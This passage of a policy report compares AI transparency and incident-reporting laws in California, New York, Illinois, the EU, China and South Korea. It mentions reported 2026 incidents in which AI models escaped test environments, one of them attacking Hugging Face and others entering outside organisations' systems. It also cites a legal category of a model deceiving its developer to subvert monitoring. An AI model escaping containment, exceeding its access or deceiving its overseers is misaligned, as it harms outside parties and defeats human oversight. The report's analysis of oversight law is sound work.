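SB 53 calls the release report a "transparency report" and requires developers to publish it before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the supported languages, the types of output (such as text or images), the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

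The seven items need not reveal anything about the model's dangers. Only large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. The act sets no minimum length or level of detail for a summary. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

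A developer may redact any document it publishes under these rules where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators can use that version later, but readers can't assume that anyone has checked the redactions, because SB 53 has no routine procedure for an official to compare the two versions.

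### What goes to the state

Large developers can replace the default three-month schedule for their summaries of risk from internal use with another reasonable schedule. They must notify the Office of Emergency Services in writing but do not need its approval. Officials must give access to the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know.

Incident reports are a duty for every frontier developer, large or not. The act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

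- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

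On the form for the 15-day report, developers give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it involved internal use. They submit these reports and the internal-use summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The 24-hour notice for an imminent danger of death or serious injury can go to a different body, such as the police, depending on the emergency.

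These definitions may not cover a case in which a model breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. On a natural reading, the developer would not have to report the attack if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model had not deceived the people monitoring it.

From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a public annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees protected as whistleblowers under the act. The act does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

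### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A second ban, on misleading statements about a company's own framework, applies only to large developers. Both bans have a good-faith exemption.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, for a "large frontier developer". The clause doesn't mention other frontier developers, although the act also places duties on them. California's attorney general might still pursue a smaller company under the Unfair Competition Law, but that route is less certain than a penalty written into the act.

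A cap of $1 million is also small for the companies it covers, at 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a developer that barely qualifies as large. A developer that breaks several rules could owe several penalties, though the act does not specify how to count violations. Whether the fines are likely to change developers' behaviour depends largely on how violations are counted and on the publicity a lawsuit would bring.

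### A smaller company releases an update

Suppose a company called Tarn trained a model, Plover, with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Tarn had revenue of $200 million in 2025 and has no affiliates. In October 2026 it trains Plover further, using another 10^25 operations, and releases the result to its customers.

The law firm Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* recommends checking computation before revenue. Plover's total is now 1.6 × 10^26 operations, over the threshold. Tarn's revenue is under $500 million, so Tarn is a frontier developer but not a large one.

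Next, Tarn has to decide whether the new Plover is "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it makes this decision, but Tarn has no framework and the act gives no test. The update lets Plover produce video for the first time and makes it much better at programming, so Tarn sensibly treats it as substantial. By release day, Tarn must publish:

- its website address and a way to contact it;
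- the release date of the updated model;
- the languages Plover supports, and its types of output, now including video;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions, such as a ban on using it for surveillance.

Tarn need not publish:

- a safety framework;
- any assessment of whether Plover could contribute to a catastrophe, or the results of one;
- whether outsiders tested the model;
- the steps it took to reduce catastrophic risk.

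Tarn also does not have to send the state summaries of risk from internal use. If it tested Plover for help with biological weapons and got a worrying result, it could lawfully withhold the result, but it could not publish a statement that the model had passed. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and it could not retaliate against safety staff who disclosed a serious danger to the attorney general.

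If Tarn's revenue for 2026 reaches $520 million, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027, and SB 53 gives it no grace period to write a framework.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers change it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended version dropped the ban and adopted California's definitions and thresholds.

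Illinois used the same model. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Main deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
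| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
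| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline until its own investigation is complete. In New York, a formal determination that an incident has occurred also starts the 72 hours.

Under a new requirement that starts in January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing an ownership statement. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company need only name owners of 50% or more. Late filers can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should show which companies consider themselves covered.

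New York gives its regulator powers that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), allows the new office to write rules for carrying out the act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore ask for more detailed release reports without new legislation.

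The New York office also has more freedom to use what developers tell it in confidence. California, Illinois and New York all exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and let officials share incident reports with other parts of government. Only New York expressly lets officials share the summaries too, and its office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the act. Developers in New York and Illinois must also get the state office or agency's agreement to file summaries less often than every three months.

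### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks, release reports and related disclosures. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical knowledge of frontier-model safety.

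Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This closes part of the gap in California's law, because someone outside the company will be able to check what was redacted. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain how the audit was done. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. If they ask to see the full report, the act still lets the developer redact it.

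An auditor will test Marlow's conduct against its own framework and the list of required subjects. The auditor could find that Marlow ran every test it promised, and sign the report, without judging whether those tests were any good. A weak framework would therefore be easier to pass than a demanding one. But an auditor with access to internal records can find a broken promise that no outside reader could detect.

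Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their release reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers comparing dozens of models would then need to copy less information by hand.

In 2027, Illinois will require release reports, and a large developer's report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework. However, Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. This gap probably will not matter much, since the same companies already need a framework in California.

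John Bailey, who compared the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute in October 2026, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Because the laws are similar, they may have influence beyond the three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. For incident reports, that would mean treating 72 hours as the deadline everywhere.

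### The federal position

No federal law requires AI developers in general to publish what they know about their models' risks. Federal politicians have put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

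An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute (pre-emption), and a court can strike one down. SB 53 therefore remains in force, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the future of the state laws as unclear. The California, New York and Illinois laws all make some allowance for federal rules. California and New York, for example, may accept incident reports that developers make under an equivalent federal standard. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. KPMG doubts whether these provisions would protect the laws from a challenge.

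Members of Congress proposed several plans in 2026, most of which would have replaced state rules with federal ones. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced an audit every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

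In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had appeared in the House in July, and Senator Maria Cantwell published her own framework in the autumn. In October, an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The proposal would cover some of the internal use that California developers now describe only in confidence.

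*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork is expensive and confusing. So far, the state laws on frontier reporting differ fairly little. A developer can write one framework and one release report for all three states, and add an audit and two ownership statements. Compliance costs would rise if New York used its power to add requirements or if more states passed laws with different definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though it describes them as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

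Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. The new majority will probably be less willing to suspend state laws without strong federal duties in their place, given how House Democrats received the June draft. But any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

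### The free-speech objection

Trump's order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which gives some protection against being made to speak. A developer could argue that SB 53 makes it publish its opinion on the disputed question of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe, and exposes it to a penalty if the state finds that opinion misleading.

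The states' best precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" cases to mention that a losing client might still owe costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule. Under that ruling, a government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test to other compelled speech.

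Later rulings limited that exception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The exception did not apply because the notices did not concern the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

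Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are closer to AI reporting. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company challenged a requirement to report to the state how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made the company reveal its views on contested political subjects. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that the law probably compelled businesses to give opinions and turned them into censors for the state. The assessments would have gone to the attorney general and not to the public, so a regulatory filing requirement may be open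 to the same challenge even if the filings are confidential.

Developers can fairly compare SB 53's risk summaries to the assessments in *NetChoice*, since both involve predicting harm. Experts also disagree about some of the subjects the summaries cover, especially whether a model could escape human control.

California has relied on the *Zauderer* exception in such cases, and its argument is stronger here. The seven basic items in a release report are plainly facts about a product. A test score is also a fact, even if people disagree about what it implies. SB 53 doesn't require a company to remove anything its users say. Nor does the company have to adopt the state's view of the danger, since it chooses its own thresholds and tests. It can redact sensitive details, and it has a defence if it made a mistaken statement reasonably and in good faith. The legislature also justified the duty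 by finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent and that the public needed accurate information.

Courts have ruled differently on different disclosure laws. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but it let a companion law on reporting greenhouse-gas emissions go ahead. Another California law requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. xAI challenged that law on free-speech and other grounds, and in March 2026 a federal district judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

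On these precedents, the duty to publish basic facts about a model looks safe. The ban on false statements looks fairly safe, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. The duty to summarise catastrophic-risk assessments is the most vulnerable to challenge, particularly where an assessment rests on judgement rather than measurement. If a court struck down that duty, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the act allows its provisions to stand separately. California would then require release reports to give the date, languages and intended uses, but nothing about risk. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same duty might survive there.

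## Reports given to regulators in the EU, China and South Korea

EU law requires a developer that sells a frontier model in Europe to explain the model's risks to a regulator in writing. This requirement would remain even if an American court struck down the duty to publish risk summaries. China and South Korea also require developers to file reports. In all three places, officials are entitled to see much more than the public is.

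### What the EU AI Act requires

The act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to the provider of any such model, and CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the cut-off as 10^23 operations in training. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model and hand it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, on request;
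- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

Only the training summary has to be public, and it is mainly useful to authors and publishers checking whether a company used their work. Many developers have published either no summary or one with little detail, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026).

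Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack, but Article 55 does not require them to publish any of this.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it doesn't consider the developer's revenue. Tarn, the smaller company that didn't have to report Plover's dangers to California, would therefore have to give the EU a full risk assessment if it sold Plover there. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules think the threshold is now too low. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety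 & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for 5 to 15 providers, and warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. A regulator that received hundreds of long reports would read few of them closely.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

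### The Code of Practice

The act gives little detail about what an adequate risk assessment involves. A group of 13 independent experts provided that detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign it, and the Commission accepts that they can show compliance with the act by adhering to it.

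Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a model documentation form before it puts a model on the EU market. The form covers the model's licence, design, size, intended uses, training method, training data, and use of computing power and energy. The company must also describe what it did to reduce bias in the data, a subject the American state laws do not cover. It must keep the form for ten years, give the latest version to the AI Office on request, and normally respond within 14 days to businesses that build on the model. The Code encourages companies to publish this information but does not require it. A bank that uses Osprey could therefore learn how Marlow chose its training data, but the bank's customers might not.

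The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the first document it requires is a safety framework. Much of the content resembles that of a framework under California's SB 53, including risk tiers and the safeguards required for each tier. The company must also estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, which SB 53 does not require. It must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

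### The Model Report

The second document is the Safety and Security Model Report, a regulatory filing on a particular model. Marlow's report on Osprey would contain, in this order:

1. a description of the model, including its design, abilities and tendencies, how Marlow trained it, how Marlow has used it (for instance to build or test other models), which versions are on offer, and how Marlow intends it to behave;
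2. the reasons for going ahead, with a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how Marlow made the decision;
3. the evidence, including estimates of each systemic risk, all relevant test results, the way Marlow ran and scored the tests, the safeguards and their limits, the security measures, and Marlow's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
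4. any reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part;
5. anything about Osprey that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a training technique that makes powerful models cheaper to build.

The third item goes well beyond an ordinary release report. For each relevant test, Marlow must supply at least five random samples of Osprey's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Marlow must also explain how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. A low score on a biological-weapons test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, and a reader can't tell that from the score alone.

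The AI Office must have access to the report by the time Osprey goes on the market, and only national security laws can justify redactions. Marlow may file up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that Marlow is acting in good faith and Marlow immediately supplies an interim report with the second and fifth items. Under the Code, Marlow does not need the Office's approval to release Osprey. Marlow sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether Osprey meets them.

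The Code's rules on updates are much clearer than the G7's phrase "significant new releases". Marlow must revise the report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Marlow would probably have to update the report before releasing the August version of Osprey, because further training has made the model refuse fewer requests. Building Osprey into a hiring tool in November is a change of use, which the Code lists as a possible reason for an update. But unfair treatment of job applicants would rarely undermine a case about systemic risk, so Marlow could probably leave the report unchanged. A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

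Signatories also commit to deadlines for incident reports, which run from when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

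This list is wider than California's. The attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 might not cover, fits the wording of the five-day category. A privacy or discrimination case could fall into the last category.

### When a signatory may publish nothing

Signatories to the Code will publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards.

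A company can skip the summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. It compares the new model with a reference model that was on the market before the Code came out or has been through the full assessment. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and no known difference would materially increase the risk. Osprey Mini is weaker than Osprey, so it would probably qualify as long as its safeguards were as good. A company whose models all qualify doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either.

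That exemption is sensible enough. The word "necessary" is more of a problem, because a company could use it to justify publishing nothing about the most powerful model it has built. Suppose Marlow releases Osprey 2, which is far better than Osprey at finding software flaws. Marlow could argue that the AI Office has the full report and is the body able to act on it, so publishing a summary would not help assess or reduce the risk.

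The Code's wording offers reasonable support for the Office's position. It expressly exempts similarly safe models from publication, and this exemption would have little purpose if companies could usually avoid publishing anyway. Signatories must also read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and outside researchers can contribute to both. On this reading, a signatory must normally publish a summary for a model that goes beyond earlier ones. But the signatory makes the first decision, and the Code provides no procedure for the public to challenge it. CSET criticises the rule for leaving outsiders little to examine.

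The Commission's list of signatories doesn't link to summaries, so readers can't tell from it which signatories have published one and which have decided they don't need to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety frameworks and model release reports that cover much of what a summary would. Because these documents are also meant to meet SB 53 and earlier promises, readers can't infer from them how the companies interpret the Code. Several smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk and so don't have to publish a summary.

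When a large developer sells in both California and the EU, California's SB 53 partly makes up for the Code of Practice's weakness on public disclosure, because Europeans can also read the risk summaries that the law requires the developer to publish. The EU's AI Office can read test samples and a justification for release, neither of which California requires.

### Who signed

The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent. (More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which has nothing to do with Model Reports.)

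xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It has therefore accepted the Model Report, the most demanding filing in the Code, although it has not taken part in the Hiroshima reports. It must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

The same applies to Meta across all three subjects. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't adhere to the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. It could write a risk assessment in its own format, but it would have to convince the AI Office that the assessment satisfies Article 55. CSET expects the Code to serve as a guide to the depth required. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies outside the Code lose the legal certainty that signatories get. Signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines,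 Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to check what providers tell it. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), its main powers are to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. If Marlow had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

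The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to several providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

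If a company ignores such a request, the Commission must issue a second, stronger one, and can fine the company only if it fails to answer that one too. The questions and answers are not public, and Virkkunen did not name the companies.

It emerged in October that the AI Office had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a Claude model that gained access to three outside organisations during tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

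Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story Reuters also carried, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The accounts of the planned investigations do not mention this incident.

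The Office's ability to use the reports it receives depends partly on its staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in Agence Europe. The experts who chaired the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which may help it decide what to investigate.

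Companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation settles whether a model is safe and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that the law neither holds them accountable for these choices nor makes them disclose them as choices. The Model Report partly addresses this, since the company must use it to justify its decision to release a model and explain how it reached that decision. But each company uses its own criteria, so the Office may struggle to compare two reports, and the public can't compare them at all. She proposes a public taxonomy in which providers would have to show which choices they made but would remain free to make them.

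### Whether testing before release is covered

The investigations may depend on whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act does not apply to them.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues by contrast that the act may cover models a company never releases. This matters particularly for OpenAI because, according to its technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that only its own staff could use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the act could apply in another way, with the incidents counting as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

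Several arguments support a wider reading. A provider must notify the Commission once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before release. The Code, which both companies signed, describes risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though it is doubtful whether that phrase fits a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment but did not. Under the act's preamble, a company's internal use of its own model counts as outside the market only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

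On the other hand, a voluntary code can't expand what the act covers. The exclusion fits OpenAI's research model fairly well if the model was still in development and served no product. The Commission's position is stronger for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because that testing came after release. Its position is also stronger if it can show that the incidents exposed a weakness in how a company manages the risks of models it does sell.

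The answer will determine how early the AI Office learns of a dangerous model. If the exclusion covers all internal testing, Marlow would not have to send the EU a Model Report on Osprey between March and June, even if Osprey escaped in April. California might learn of the escape sooner, through the confidential filings it receives on internal use. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

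### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 explicitly excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a powerful model internally without filing anything under the measures.

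Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. The authorities interpret these criteria broadly enough to include general chatbots.

The algorithm filing follows 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company uses an online system to submit its name, the type of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public. If the filing is complete, the authorities have 30 working days to register it and issue a number, which the company must display.

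The security assessment is the more demanding part. The company files it with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and that office passes it to the national one. The filing also includes the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions the company used to test the model. In practice the company must complete the filing before opening the service to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

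A technical standard from February 2024 specified how to do the assessment, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 text required a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. The standard's categories of unacceptable content include discrimination and privacy violations, but the first is content that violates "core socialist values". A company could fail because its model produced political speech that would raise no safety concern in Europe or California.

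An EU provider argues in its Model Report that its model's risks are acceptable by criteria it chose itself, whereas a Chinese company must pass a test with criteria set by the state. Shared criteria make results easier to compare, and the regulator can refuse a service that falls short, but a fixed test of answers reveals less about what a model might do as an agent. Article 19 also requires companies to explain to inspectors, on request, the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work.

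The public sees very little of what providers file. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, giving each one's name, company, province and filing number, and it counted 302 by the end of 2024. An application must show which filed model it uses. The assessment reports and test results stay with the authorities, who must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Article 10 of the measures does require providers to state publicly whom their service is for and what uses it is suitable for.

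### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model but much less demanding. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a training-compute threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The decree also lets the Ministry of Science and ICT add criteria. A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the ministry.

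The act does not require the company or the ministry to publish that submission. Users must get advance notice that a product uses generative AI, and a label on its output, but neither describes the model's risks.

The public can learn more about "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening job applicants, deciding on loans and supporting medical care. South Korea's decree requires companies that provide these systems to post the main points of their risk management and user protection on their websites, except for trade secrets. If Marlow sold its hiring tool in Seoul, applicants could read how the company planned to protect them, but only the ministry would receive Marlow's assessment of whether Osprey might escape the company's control. In California, Marlow would have to publish a summary about catastrophic risk but nothing about hiring.

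A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several thresholds, such as a million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results on the company's behalf.

Enforcement of South Korea's AI Basic Act is weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a company failed to submit its safety results, the ministry would have to investigate and order it to correct the failure, and could fine it only if it disobeyed the order. For a frontier developer, the order and any publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

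Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no comparable filing duty and no fines, and relies on government guidance and companies' voluntary cooperation.

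## Which risks must be covered

The laws and codes on AI reporting mean different things by "risk". There is no standard classification, but most cases fit under one or more of four headings:

- A safety risk is a risk of death, injury or serious damage to property, whether because someone misuses a model, it malfunctions or it escapes control.
- A fairness risk is a risk that a model treats some groups of people worse than others, either by repeating prejudices about them or by working less well for them.
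- A privacy risk is a risk that a model reveals personal information or helps someone work it out.
- A societal risk is a risk to something people share, such as fair elections, a reliable press or the climate. It may not show up as harm to any particular person.

Official texts often use "societal" more loosely. The White House commitments, for instance, give bias and discrimination as examples of societal risks.

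### Four lists compared

The table compares the risks named in four instruments. The Hiroshima and White House entries are based on what companies are asked to test for as well as what they are asked to publish. "Must assess" and "must consider" are different duties under the EU Code.

| | Hiroshima code | White House commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with a binding act | Law with penalties |
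| Weapons | Named | Named, except nuclear | Must assess | Catastrophic scale only |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Must assess | Catastrophic scale only, and only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Names models that copy themselves or train other models | Names models that copy themselves | Must assess | Catastrophic scale only |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Named | Must consider | Not covered |
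| Privacy | Named | Named as a research topic, not as content for reports | Must consider | Not covered |
| Disinformation | Named | Not named | Must assess large-scale manipulation and consider false content | Not covered |
| Other social harm | Names threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community | Societal risks in general | Must consider, for example, mental health, the environment and concentration of power | Not covered, apart from very large crimes by an unsupervised model |

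The two voluntary texts list most of these risks, and the G7 list is longer. SB 53, the only one of the four texts that is itself a law, omits most of the risks in the lower half of the table, as do the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it.

SB 53 is narrow even on cyberattacks. If a criminal gang directed Osprey step by step through an attack that cost hospitals $2 billion, the attack would probably fall outside SB 53's definition because humans were in charge. The EU Code would cover it, since its cyber category includes making sophisticated attacks easier for people to carry out.

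### Fundamental rights in the EU Code

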